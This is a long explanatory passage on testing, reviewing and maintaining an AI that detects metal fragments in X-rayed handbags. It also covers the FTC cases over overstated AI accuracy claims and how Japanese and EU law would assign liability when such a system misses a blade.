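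A few planted images are a weak measure of any one person's performance. At that airport, separating stronger from weaker screeners with the minimum recommended reliability took roughly 100 images per screener. An average of 214 gave the higher reliability recommended for decisions that affect someone's job. If K has three reviewers, each will see about 33 a year. K can use the results to judge the review as a whole, but it shouldn't discipline anyone over them.

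K also has to keep planting metal in the images after it measures the detection rate. If 1% of the images contain planted metal during the test and K then stops planting it, metal will appear a hundred times less often than it did in the test, and the measured rate will no longer apply.

### Measure the AI and the reviewer together

If the AI misses 2% of the metal and a reviewer misses 20%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 0.4% gets past both. As with two AIs, that works only if their misses are independent, and usually both have trouble with the same objects. Suppose that one person reviews every image the AI passes:

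| Position of metal | Share of objects | AI misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 80% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Behind a component | 20% | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| **All objects** | 100% | 2% | 20% | 1.0% |

The AI and the reviewer fail independently within each position, yet they both miss 1.0% of all objects, two and a half times the 0.4% that multiplication gives. In general, if A is the AI's miss rate and R is the reviewer's:

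share missed by both = A × R + covariance

The covariance, which measures how far the two kinds of miss occur together, is 0.6 percentage points here. It would be larger if the word "clean" on the screen made reviewers less careful.

K's actual arrangement has more steps, because staff open the flagged bags and reviewers see only some of the others. Its combined detection rate is:

D = a × u + (1 − a) × s × r

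- a is the share of metal that the AI flags.
- u is the share of correctly flagged bags in which staff find the metal.
- s is the share of the AI's misses that reach a reviewer.
- r is the share of those misses that the reviewer finds.

Suppose the AI flags 98% of contaminated bags and staff find the metal in every one of them. Suppose also that in every contaminated bag the AI misses, the metal is behind components, so the bag goes to a reviewer. If reviewers find the metal in 40% of these bags, as in the table, D is 98.8%, and the example line misses 0.6 contaminated bags a year.

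The value of u usually gets too little attention. About 61 of every 62 flagged bags are clean, so staff may start to search them carelessly. If they overlook the metal in one in 20 of the contaminated bags that the AI flags, the line lets through two or three more contaminated bags a year, which is more than a perfect reviewer could prevent. K can measure u by hiding numbered pieces of metal in bags that the AI then flags.

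To measure r, K needs images in which the AI missed metal, because metal that the AI detects never reaches this reviewer. J can produce them by adding metal to thousands of clean images and keeping the ones that the AI passes. If K uses these for its 100 planted images a year and reviewers find 40, r is probably between 30% and 50%. A test with ordinary blades in plain view would give a much higher figure, and K would learn almost nothing from it about how often reviewers find the metal that the AI misses.

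Huegli and colleagues measured the combined rate directly in their airport experiment. The machine alone flagged 75% of the bombs, and screeners working with it found 90% to 93%, so they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the machine missed. However, 24% of the bags contained a weapon or bomb, so screeners would probably find a smaller share of the missed bombs at a real checkpoint, where threats are much rarer.

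### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

The process can fail even when the reviewer is right. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software, which had raised no alarm before the Antioch shooting, flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student had been eating crisps, and the software had apparently mistaken the crumpled bag for a gun.

The principal later wrote to families that the school district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal, reportedly unaware of the cancellation, had contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the 16-year-old and searched him. Omnilert said its process had worked as intended.

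The reviewers corrected the AI's error, but their correction didn't stop the response. A test that scored only the reviewers' decisions would have counted Kenwood as a success. The district could have found the weakness by running a drill in which staff cancelled a practice alert and checked that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation.

K's line could fail in a similar way. On a belt moving at 0.5 metres a second, a bag travels 15 metres during a 30-second review, and it may be in a carton by the time the reviewer rejects it. K should hold each bag until the reviewer has decided, and count a planted object as found only when its bag reaches the reject bin.

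### Does review just move the blame?

Ben Green, a policy researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway makes a faulty algorithm look safe and moves responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the algorithm to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

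The objection applies strongly to K's reviewers, who see one contaminated bag a year, after thousands of clean ones, on a screen that may already display "clean". When they miss it, the log will show that a person approved the image.

The best reply is that K can test the review along with the rest of the system. Green also wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. This is easier in a factory than in much of government. K puts the metal in the test bags and so knows which ones contain it, while an official who decides whether to release a defendant before trial may never learn whether the opposite decision would have been better.

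Testing doesn't determine who is to blame for a miss, so K should record the measured rate and which manager accepted it. If reviewers find 40% of the hidden metal that the AI misses, a reviewer working as well as usual will probably miss the next blade that gets past the AI, and K would have little reason to blame that on one person's carelessness. The figure might also persuade K to change the process. At 40%, the 83 hours of review leave 0.6 misses a year. Turning the same bags on their side and X-raying them again leaves about 0.5, takes 42 hours, and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert for an object they almost never see.

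## Tell the operator the limits and correct faults found in use

By now J knows how often the AI misses blades behind buckles, at what X-ray output it starts to fail, and which bags a person should look at. K knows only what J passes on. Under the two explanation measures on METI's list, J should clearly explain "performance limitations and residual risks" to K and specify when a person has to judge. METI gives no format or example for either.

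The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI, give more detail. Developers should warn that accuracy may change or fall short of expectations once the AI is in use. They should also explain each update and the reasons for it. A provider, here K, should examine how its users' surroundings differ from those the developer had in mind.

J could meet the first of these with a sentence such as "accuracy may vary with conditions of use". That is true of every AI, so K can't act on it.

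### Rewriting "98% detection"

A usable statement gives the conditions J tested, the detection rate in each with its uncertainty, the known weak conditions, the rules for human review, and the changes that make the figures invalid. Suppose J planted 500 steel objects, a fifth of them behind components. The statement for the example line might then look like this, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Item | Version 2.0, threshold 0.50 |
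|---|---|
| **Objects covered** | Steel, at least 2.5 mm long |
| **Tested conditions** | L's 12 current bag models; belt at 0.3 to 0.5 m/s; X-ray output at least 93% of a new tube's; detector cleaned within the last 7 days |
| **All planted objects** | 490 of 500 found, 98% (96% to 99%) |
| **In the open** | 398 of 400 found, 99.5% (98.2% to 99.9%) |
| **Behind a component** | 92 of 100 found, 92% (85% to 96%) |
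| **Worst known condition** | Blade lying flat behind a metal buckle: 15 of 20 found, 75% (51% to 91%) |
| **False alarms** | 750 of 25,000 bags, 3% (2.8% to 3.2%) |
| **Not covered** | Smaller objects (the AI found 10 of 20 at 1 mm); other metals; blades inside folded straps, which J has not tested |
| **When a person must judge** | Open every flagged bag. Look at the image of every bag that has a dense component or is a new model, whatever its score |
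| **Remaining risk** | About one miss a year among 50 contaminated bags, before human review. Reviewers found 40 of 100 planted objects that the AI had missed |
| **Changes that void the figures** | A new version, threshold, detector or bag model; any reading outside the tested conditions |

With separate rates for each position, K can work out how many misses to expect from its own mix of metal. If half the metal lies behind components, the AI will miss about two bags a year, or about four at the worse end of both ranges. K might then decide to turn the bags with dense components on their side and X-ray them again, which the 98% figure alone would have given it no reason to do.

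The statement also helps K refuse work. If a toy maker asks K to look for broken needle tips 1 mm long, K can see that the AI finds only about half of them. If a manager wants to run the belt at 0.6 metres a second before Christmas, K knows that nobody has tested the AI at that speed.

K still has to compare each tested condition with its own logs. For example, J may believe that K cleans the detector every week when K actually cleans it irregularly.

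A long statement can easily go unread. J should keep it to about a page and build the most important rules into the software where possible. For example, the system could hold any bag whose model isn't on the list until a person has looked at it. This is much safer than relying on the night shift to remember a written rule.

### When claims outrun tests

J may worry that a competitor will win the contract by prominently advertising "98%". US regulators have penalised sellers for such claims, though under advertising law rather than AI safety rules.

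In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv Technologies of making deceptive claims about its AI weapons scanners, which were used in more than 800 schools. According to the complaint, Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student.

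The school responded by raising the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to a court filing reported by Gizmodo. In a school of 1,000 students, that would mean about 500 needless checks each morning instead of 250. Before signing their contracts, schools could have used the information Evolv gave customers when it introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023: the scanners would still miss some knives, false alarms would increase, and schools might need more staff.

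A federal court entered the agreed order on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs only if it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It also allowed some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 to cancel. Schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days could not use the order to cancel, presumably because they had been able to see the false alarms during the pilot. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

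A week after suing Evolv, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the training images came from only about 100,000 people, and that software had generated variants of those images. J would make the same mistake if it X-rayed ten blades from 15 angles each and reported 150 tests.

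In a statement printed in the Federal Register's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Commissioner Andrew Ferguson added that the software was not among the hundred best that the US standards agency NIST had tested. People disagree about what "zero bias" means, and he didn't want the FTC to settle the question. But because IntelliVision had used the term without defining it, he thought the company needed evidence for every reasonable reading, including equal error rates across sexes and races.

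His argument also applies to "98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or larger". A buyer could reasonably take that to mean the AI finds 98% of 1 mm objects, or 98% of objects behind a buckle. A developer who has evidence only for a mixture of sizes and positions should state the mixture.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, requires IntelliVision to record the dates, methods and results of its tests, the number and source of the images, any changes it made to angles or lighting, and anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". J could use this as a checklist for the records behind its own statement, including the last item, which developers probably leave out most often.

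The closest parallel to J's figure involves text, not images. Workado advertised that its software could tell AI writing from human writing with over 98% accuracy "across all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model only for academic writing, and that independent tests on general content found 53% accuracy. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if half the texts came from AI. An accuracy figure that is true for one kind of input can be badly wrong for another, and a buyer who sees only "98%" can't tell which kind the seller tested.

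All three companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the claims were false.

### From a missed blade to a report

Even a good statement will be wrong somewhere, and J can correct it only with K's help, starting with K's log. For each bag, K should keep the raw image, score, threshold, version number, any reviewer's decision, lot number, and the belt speed and X-ray output at the time. At 10 megabytes an image, a year's images from the example line fit on a one-terabyte disk.

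K has to keep the images of the bags that the AI passed, since every miss is among them. In METI's case, if K had saved only the flagged images, investigators might never have learned that the blade lay behind a component. METI doesn't say how long to keep these records, but a few months is too short because a bag may sit in a shop for a year before it injures anyone.

K should then report significant misses to J. METI doesn't define "significant", so J and K need their own definition, such as any steel object of at least 2.5 mm that the AI passed, even if a reviewer caught it in time. A miss that a reviewer catches is the same AI failure as one that leads to an accident, and J can learn as much from it.

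K should send the report within a day, without waiting to learn the cause, and check the images of the other bags in the lot. Box-cutter blades snap into segments, so another bag may contain a piece. Checking 500 images at 30 seconds each takes about four hours.

Operators may stop reporting because each report takes time and may look like an admission of fault, and because they may never hear what was done about it. They can also lose patience with the system. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that had agreed to help train a weapons detector but switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. J should tell K the outcome of every report and agree in advance on how many false alarms K will have to accept.

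### Find the cause

J should first try to reproduce the miss by scanning the same blade in the same position ten times. If the AI flags it in most passes, K was probably unlucky. If the AI never flags it, J has found a condition the AI handles poorly, and can check the image, the labels, the training examples, the model and the threshold, as it did when raising accuracy. The fault may also lie outside the model. The computer may have been restarting when the bag went past, or the reject arm may not have moved after a reviewer rejected the bag.

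One miss is no sign that the AI has become worse. Even at a steady 98%, chance alone would make the example line miss three or more bags in about 8% of years and four or more in about 2%.

Still, a single miss can reveal a condition missing from the statement. J should add it to the statement and the review rules straight away, because a new version of the AI may take months and another blade with the same condition may arrive before then.

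### Correct one fault without causing another

J should add the missed bag to a permanent test set that every later version has to pass, a practice software engineers call regression testing. A single image is a weak test because a model can memorise it, so J might plant 40 more blades in similar positions, keeping 20 for the permanent set and using 20 for training. The two groups should come from different bags and lots. The image from the accident should stay out of the training data.

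If the missed bag scored just below the threshold, J may only have to lower the threshold slightly. A confident miss usually needs retraining.

Retraining can improve a model's performance in one condition and worsen it in another, because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same adjustable values. Training on blades behind buckles changes values that the model also uses to recognise needles in seams. If the new training data contain few needles, little corrects those changes. In the extreme case, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, the model loses most of an ability.

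Suppose J retrains version 2.0 and tests both versions on the same 500 objects:

| Objects | Planted | Version 2.0 finds | Version 2.1 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a component | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| Needles in the open | 50 | 49 | 44 |
| Other objects in the open | 350 | 349 | 349 |
| **All objects** | 500 | 490 | 491 |

Version 2.1 raises the overall detection rate from 98.0% to 98.2%, but its detection rate for needles falls from 98% to 88%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would release it. If version 2.1 missed five needles that the previous version found, and found none that the previous version missed, the chance of such a one-sided result from two equally good versions is one in 32. That is enough reason for J to plant more needles before going further.

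The usual remedy is to retrain on the old and new examples together. J could also run both versions and flag any bag that either one flags. That would keep the gains of both, but false alarms could rise from 3% to as much as 6%. K's staff have 100 hours a year to open the bags and would need up to 200.

METI's sixth case shows how an ordinary software update can do the same kind of damage. A 300 kg warehouse robot has no bugs on delivery, but a later update makes it underestimate its stopping distance under certain conditions, and it hits a worker. Repeating the original braking tests after the update might have exposed the bug, if those tests covered those conditions.

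### Release a numbered version

Passing the permanent test set shows that old faults haven't returned. It doesn't give a detection rate for the new statement, because the set is full of unusually hard cases. J needs freshly planted objects to measure that rate.

J can then run the new version silently beside the old one. In two working weeks, both versions would score the same 4,000 or so bags, and K's inspectors would need to check only the bags on which the two disagree.

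The version number should cover the threshold and the image processing as well as the model, since a change to any of them can change the verdict. J should also record which data the model was trained on. With each release, K should get a note of what changed and why, and a new statement of limits. K should be able to return to the previous version within minutes, and to postpone an update that arrives in its busiest week.

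### Notice a decline when nobody knows the answers

So far, each correction has started when somebody noticed a miss. Accuracy can also decline gradually as the machine, the bags or the metal change. Engineers call this drift, and K might not hear about any of the extra misses it causes.

K gets hardly any contaminated bags to learn from, but plenty of clean ones. On a normal day of 400 bags, the AI flags about 12. The ageing tube described earlier, which lowers every score by half a standard deviation, would cut this to about four. A count that low would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 100, so K should check the machine if it happens two or three days in a row. K therefore has to watch for decreases in the number of flags as well as increases.

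The scores give an even faster warning. The average of 400 scores normally varies from day to day by only about a twentieth of the standard deviation of a single score, or somewhat more if bags from the same lot are alike. If the average shifted by half the standard deviation of a single score, the change would stand out on the first day.

A shift in scores doesn't prove that detection has become worse, because L may have sent plainer bags. K can tell which has happened by scanning the same test piece every morning, such as a steel blade behind a brass plate. If the test piece's score falls, the machine or the software has probably changed. If it stays the same while the bags' scores move, the bags have changed.

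None of this detects a change that affects only the metal. If L's workers switch to thinner cutter blades, the clean bags and the test piece look the same as before. So K has to keep planting metal, including the new blades, and L has to tell K when its workers change tools.

Suppose K plants 20 objects a month, which takes about 100 minutes, and investigates whenever the AI misses two or more. If the detection rate were still 98%, K would investigate needlessly in about 6% of months. If the rate had fallen to 90%, K would investigate in about 61% of months, so it would probably notice the decline within two months. A smaller decline, such as to 96%, could go unnoticed for much longer.

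### Models that keep learning

The versions described here are fixed, so the AI doesn't change until J releases a new one. Some systems instead adjust themselves as they run and can adapt to a new bag model within days.

An AI that learns from the bags it inspects needs someone to supply the right answers. Nobody opens most of the bags it passes, so it has to treat its own "clean" results as correct. If it keeps passing bags that contain needles from a faulty sewing machine, it will learn that needles are a normal part of a bag and will pass the next one with even more confidence.

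METI considers it important for K to use the foreign objects and errors it encounters for "continued learning", and lists this beside checking performance under real conditions. METI doesn't say whether the model should update itself or the developer should retrain it from time to time. Periodic retraining fits the rest of the list better, because K also has to manage models and thresholds and check whether the model's behaviour has changed, which is hard to do if the model keeps updating itself.

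METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications allow for both kinds of model, but ask developers and providers to tell others when an AI's output may change through learning. The draft European rules for medicine manufacturing keep models that learn during use out of critical applications.

The time needed for testing probably determines how often K should update the model. Each update voids the figures in the statement, so somebody has to repeat the 12-hour test with 149 planted bags. Weekly updates would require almost 650 hours of testing a year, while the AI saves K only about 415 hours of inspection. Four numbered versions a year would require about 50 hours.

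## How the measures count when someone is harmed

Even if J and K take every measure, the AI on the example line will miss about one contaminated bag a year. One of those bags may injure someone, as the blade injured V, and a court may have to decide who pays. V has no contract with K or J, so V would have to sue either of them under tort law.

### Negligence and product liability

Japanese tort law gives V two main options. One is a negligence claim under Article 709 of the Civil Code. V has to prove that a firm could have foreseen the harm, that it breached a duty to avoid it, and that the breach caused the injury. METI explains that the care required depends on the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, and the attention a reasonable person in the same job would give.

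The other is the Product Liability Act, under which V has to prove a defect instead of negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety it should normally have. The Act covers only movable goods. These include a bag or a robot with AI inside it, but not software on its own. J supplied only software, so V would have to prove that J was negligent.

Negligence is awkward to apply to AI because courts usually ask whether somebody made a careless decision, and nobody at K looked at the image of V's bag. METI's solution depends on whether people use the AI to help them decide or rely on it to decide for them.

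### AI that assists and AI that decides

METI calls the first kind "assistive/supportive" and thinks most current AI belongs to it. A person makes the final decision, and that person's legal responsibility is much the same as it would be without AI. In METI's first hypothetical case, a lorry driver hesitates at a narrow road but follows the AI's route and runs off the road. The driver is probably negligent, because anyone driving a large lorry could see the danger. The developer is unlikely to be liable, because it had told the haulage firm that drivers must check the road.

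The Fukushima District Court reached a similar result in a real case in 2018. A car navigation system had led a driver down a narrow road where overgrown trees scratched the car. The court held that the driver should have judged the road independently, so the guidance was not the legal cause of the scratches.

In the second kind, which METI calls "dependable/substitutive", the firm relies on the AI's output without a person making the final decision. METI therefore looks instead at how well the firm built and ran the process around the AI. It also expects more of the developer, because a wrong output can injure someone directly.

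A firm can't choose the second category just to avoid checking the AI's work. The developer must have supplied the AI as a substitute for human judgment, and the AI must pass two tests:

- **Necessity.** Leaving the decision to the AI must bring benefits that are hard to achieve with a person involved, such as handling a volume of work that people couldn't get through.
- **Accuracy and safety.** The AI must meet the level society expects. For now, that usually means doing the job at least as well as a reasonable person.

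An AI that performs worse than a person in some conditions can still pass the second test if human checks or other equipment bring the whole process up to standard. K's review of bags with dense components could therefore help justify relying on the AI for other bags.

To show that an AI passes, METI suggests starting with the developer's test results and known error patterns, then testing the AI in the real operating environment. If J never measured the detection rate behind buckles, K would have less evidence that it was entitled to rely on the AI at all.

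### The cash-machine judgments

METI bases this approach on two Supreme Court judgments about cash machines. In the 1993 case, someone without authority had withdrawn money with a genuine card and the correct PIN. The bank's terms excluded liability for this, and the court held that they applied unless there were exceptional circumstances, such as poor management of PINs by the bank. Although the card's magnetic stripe contained the PIN in encoded form, which anyone with a commercial card reader and some computing skill could decode, the court did not consider the card so insecure that the bank should lose its protection.

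In 2003 the court said that, to be free of negligence, a bank must take care in managing the whole system to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible. This includes telling depositors that they can withdraw money by machine. Depositors who don't know this presumably have less reason to guard their passbooks and PINs.

No bank employee approved these withdrawals, so the court looked at how the bank had set up and managed the system. METI would treat K the same way.

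The comparison is useful but imperfect. As METI acknowledges, both judgments concerned payments to the wrong person rather than tort. The cash machines also worked as designed, since the card and PIN were correct, while K's AI gave a wrong answer. A closer comparison would be a cash machine that accepted one wrong PIN in 50, and a court might judge a bank that installed one much more harshly.

### Who would pay for V's injury

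METI thinks J's AI very probably belongs in the second category. It halved the inspection time, which supports necessity, and METI considers its detection rate higher than the standard in the 2014 judgment on bag inspection. METI's conclusions for the three companies are roughly these:

| | What V would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| **L, the bag maker** | The bag had a defect that caused the injury | Liable |
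| **K, the operator** | K was negligent in building or running the inspection process | Not liable if K did both properly |
| **J, the developer** | J was negligent in designing the AI or explaining its limits | Unlikely to be liable if accuracy meets the human work standard and the contract with K |

V's easiest claim is against L. A blade left in a bag is a manufacturing defect, so L is liable however careful the inspection was. The result would be the same if L had inspected the bags itself. V therefore has a good chance of compensation without finding out how a neural network missed the blade. L could then try to recover the money from K for breach of contract, but it would have to show that K's work fell short of the care required.

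K has no duty to verify and correct every AI output if it built and ran the process properly. Such a duty would remove most of the benefit of using the AI, because looking at every image the AI passes takes almost as long as inspecting without it.

But V's lawyers could still question how K chose the images for review. Suppose J had told K that the AI found only 75% of blades lying flat behind buckles, and K still sent human reviewers only the images the AI was uncertain about. V could reasonably argue that K had chosen badly which images to review. If J had never looked for this weakness, or had found it and not told K, V would have a better argument against J.

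K could bring a claim against J after compensating V, or V or L could claim against J directly. K's claim would depend mostly on its contract with J. METI expects a court hearing a direct claim to focus on design, especially whether J reduced the chance of a miss as far as possible, given that the inspection was meant to keep products safe. The court would also consider whether J had told K where people should stay involved.

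METI thinks J is unlikely to be liable to V if the AI meets both of the standards in the table, because no developer can guarantee that an AI will always work as intended. But METI doesn't say which accuracy figure a court should use. The AI might find 98% of all objects but only 75% of blades hidden behind buckles, the kind that injured V. J's best evidence would be a test in which K's inspectors and the AI examined the same hidden blades. If the inspectors found 50%, J could show that the AI was better than people even at finding these blades. If they found 90%, the overall 98% would be a much weaker defence.

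If V proved negligence against both J and K, and their failures together caused the injury, each would be liable to V for the full amount. A contract between J and K could set how they share the cost, but it would not reduce what V could claim from either.

### What following the guidelines proves

Whether a firm followed the AI Guidelines for Business does not by itself determine whether it was negligent. According to METI, following them can help a firm in two ways. If the firm analysed the risks properly and an unusual one still appears, its analysis is evidence that the harm was hard to foresee. If the firm knew about a risk and took reasonable steps against it, those steps are evidence that it met its duty to avoid the harm.

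J's testing records could therefore help or harm its defence. A note that reads "blades behind buckles: 15 of 20 found" proves that J knew about the weakness. A cynical developer might stop testing before finding such a weakness.

That would probably be a bad strategy. V has to prove that J could have foreseen the harm, not that J actually did. Position is also on METI's list of conditions that developers should check, so J would struggle to argue that nobody could have thought of it. J would be in greater danger if it found a weakness and did nothing about it. A record of the 75% result, together with a new review rule and a warning to K, would be much better for J than no record.

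Certificates and industry standards carry similar weight. METI would count checking that a supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as one sign of reasonable care. But the certificate mainly covers how a firm manages its AI, so it doesn't show that a particular model can find a blade. In 2007 one Japanese court was willing to presume that a child seat that met the national standard restrained a child safely, unless special circumstances suggested otherwise. Another court held the same year that failing to meet a national standard did not in itself make a product defective.

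### The robot and the stepladder

V's position changes when the recognition system is inside a product. In METI's sixth case, manufacturer M sells a warehouse robot to a logistics firm, N. Because the robot is a movable product, an injured worker can make a product liability claim against M.

In one version of the accident, a worker is carrying a stepladder sideways on one shoulder. The robot has a camera and an AI that should recognise people and slow the robot down early, but the AI doesn't recognise this unusual outline as a person. The worker then steps suddenly into the robot's path. A separate protective stop activates, but too late to prevent a collision.

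METI thinks a court is unlikely to find a design defect here. The court would ask whether M had improved the AI as far as reasonably possible and tested it close to real operating conditions, much as it would with J. M had also warned N about unusual outlines and built in the protective stop in case the AI failed. N might be liable for letting the robots run while workers dealt with a breakdown. K's line had no similar backup for the bags that the AI passed with high confidence.

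METI describes two ways to measure the safety of such a robot. The statistical measure compares its accident rate with that of the work it replaces. The case-by-case measure is whether the robot was safe enough in the situation that led to the accident, judged, for example, by whether an ordinary forklift driver would have avoided it.

The statistical measure needs a lot of data. Suppose forklifts injure someone once every 100,000 operating hours, and N's ten robots run for a combined 60,000 hours a year. Even if the robots were no safer than forklifts, they would have about a 55% chance of going a year without injuring anyone. Showing with 95% confidence that their injury rate was lower would take 300,000 hours without an injury, or five years.

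The two measures can also conflict. In another version of the accident, the robot already has the stopping-distance bug when M delivers it, and it hits a worker who has walked into its path from the side. Injuries in N's warehouse may have fallen since the robots arrived, which counts against a defect, but a forklift driver might well have seen the worker and stopped. METI therefore also asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. A robot without the bug clearly would have, so a court would probably find a defect.

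METI's reasoning about this robot does not apply to every robot. N's warehouse is closed to the public, and N can train the people who work there. A robot that moves among children or elderly people may have to meet a stricter standard.

If an update after delivery introduces the bug, product liability is less certain, because courts judge whether a product was defective when it was delivered. METI's study group was divided. One view was that the bug counts only if the robot already had a defect at delivery that made an update necessary. The other was that a manufacturer that sells a robot intending to update it should be responsible for it until the last update. The second view seems better for recognition systems, since an update can change what the system detects without changing its hardware. Even under the first view, the worker could sue M for negligence.

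### The EU's AI Act

The European Union turns several items on METI's list into binding requirements, but only for AI that its AI Act classifies as high-risk. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, including firms based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, so a Japanese developer could be covered. Four articles correspond most closely to METI's measures:

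| Article | Main requirement | Closest measure on METI's list |
|---|---|---|
| **9** | Manage foreseeable risks, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Realistic testing; finding hard-to-detect conditions |
| **13** | Give users the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it | Explaining limits and remaining risks |
| **14** | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay alert to automation bias | Deciding where a person must judge |
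| **15** | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life | Raising accuracy; checking stability |

The Act is more specific than METI in places, for example in requiring thresholds before testing starts. But it doesn't set a general minimum detection rate either.

These articles don't apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The position now differs from one kind of system to another:

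| System | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition, where the Act permits it | The four articles apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical imaging devices that need outside assessment | They apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Safety AI in machinery, such as a warehouse robot | Machinery law must include equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| AI that screens bags at airports | Aviation security rules apply instead, and their authors must take the Act's requirements into account |
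| J's AI for handbags | Probably not high-risk |

The Omnibus excludes AI that handles only "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations" from the definition of a safety component. An AI that checks stitching would qualify for this exclusion, but J's AI is a borderline case because it looks for objects that can cut people. It is probably still not high-risk, because a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that certain EU laws cover and that needs outside assessment, and those laws don't cover ordinary handbags. The Act's rules on biometric identification probably wouldn't cover the gun-detection cameras at Antioch, because they look for objects rather than identifying people.

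The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) are meant to help with such questions but are not binding. They give AI collision detection in machinery as an example of a safety component, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that adding a human reviewer doesn't change whether a system in one of the Act's listed areas is high-risk. Under METI's approach, by contrast, a person's final decision can move an AI into the assistive category and shift most of the responsibility to the user.

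M can't wait until 2028 to make its robots safe. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the general health and safety requirements for machines apply in full even though standards for AI in machinery aren't available yet. Developers with high-risk systems already on the market get more time, because most such systems become subject to the new requirements only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A major update could therefore bring an old face recognition system under the Act.

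### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will probably matter more to someone like V. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive*. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so if V's accident happened in a country with the new rules, V could try to sue J without proving negligence. V would still have to show that the AI was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Showing a defect could be difficult, because an AI whose developer openly states that it misses 2% of metal objects isn't necessarily defective. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive covers injuries but not purely financial losses. L therefore couldn't use it to recover sales lost because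 of the accident.

The rules on software updates are clearer than in Japan. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update while it still controls the software, and also for failing to supply a needed security update.

The directive also makes it easier for V to prove a claim. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If a case is so complex that V would find it excessively difficult to prove, V may have to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the harm, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption. Business representatives worry about these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that participants at a Brussels meeting in March 2026 warned of more lawsuits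 and of rules that differ between countries.

Many countries were slow to act. The law firm Covington (2025), in an overview updated in August 2026, listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Eight others, including Germany, had published bills. Januschewsky reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. A developer selling across Europe should therefore check each country's law.

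The directive doesn't cover negligence. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Vague standards and no rulings

Japanese developers may find METI's wording too vague to tell them when they would be liable. No court has yet ruled directly on how to judge the user of a substitutive AI. Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”*, conclude that only future rulings will settle how much care each party owes.

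METI acknowledges that rulings will take a long time to accumulate and offers its guidance as a starting point until then. That is fair, but it doesn't help J decide whether to buy a second X-ray view this year. A contract with K that states a detection rate and a test would remove some of the uncertainty.

### When the developer has the evidence

V's lawyers would have to prove negligence, which would be difficult in practice because J has the training data and test results, and K has the images and logs.

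A Japanese court can order J or K to produce documents. If either refuses, or destroys a document to keep it from V, the court may accept V's account of what it contained. If V also has hardly any other way to prove a fact, the court may accept that fact as true. J could object that its test records are trade secrets, and the court would then weigh the harm of disclosure against V's need for the evidence. Members of METI's study group worried that firms might settle to avoid disclosure, which could keep information about a dangerous weakness from other developers and operators.

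Courts can also presume negligence in exceptional cases. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that if a doctor ignores the precautions in a medicine's package insert and harm results, the doctor is presumed negligent unless there was a good reason. If J's written limits required K to look at every bag with a dense component and K didn't, V could argue for a similar presumption. In a 1994 case about a river barrage, a court required the defendant, which held the safety documents, to show first that the structure was safe. METI warns that courts can't simply apply these rules to AI, but considers them a useful reference, especially where lives are at risk.

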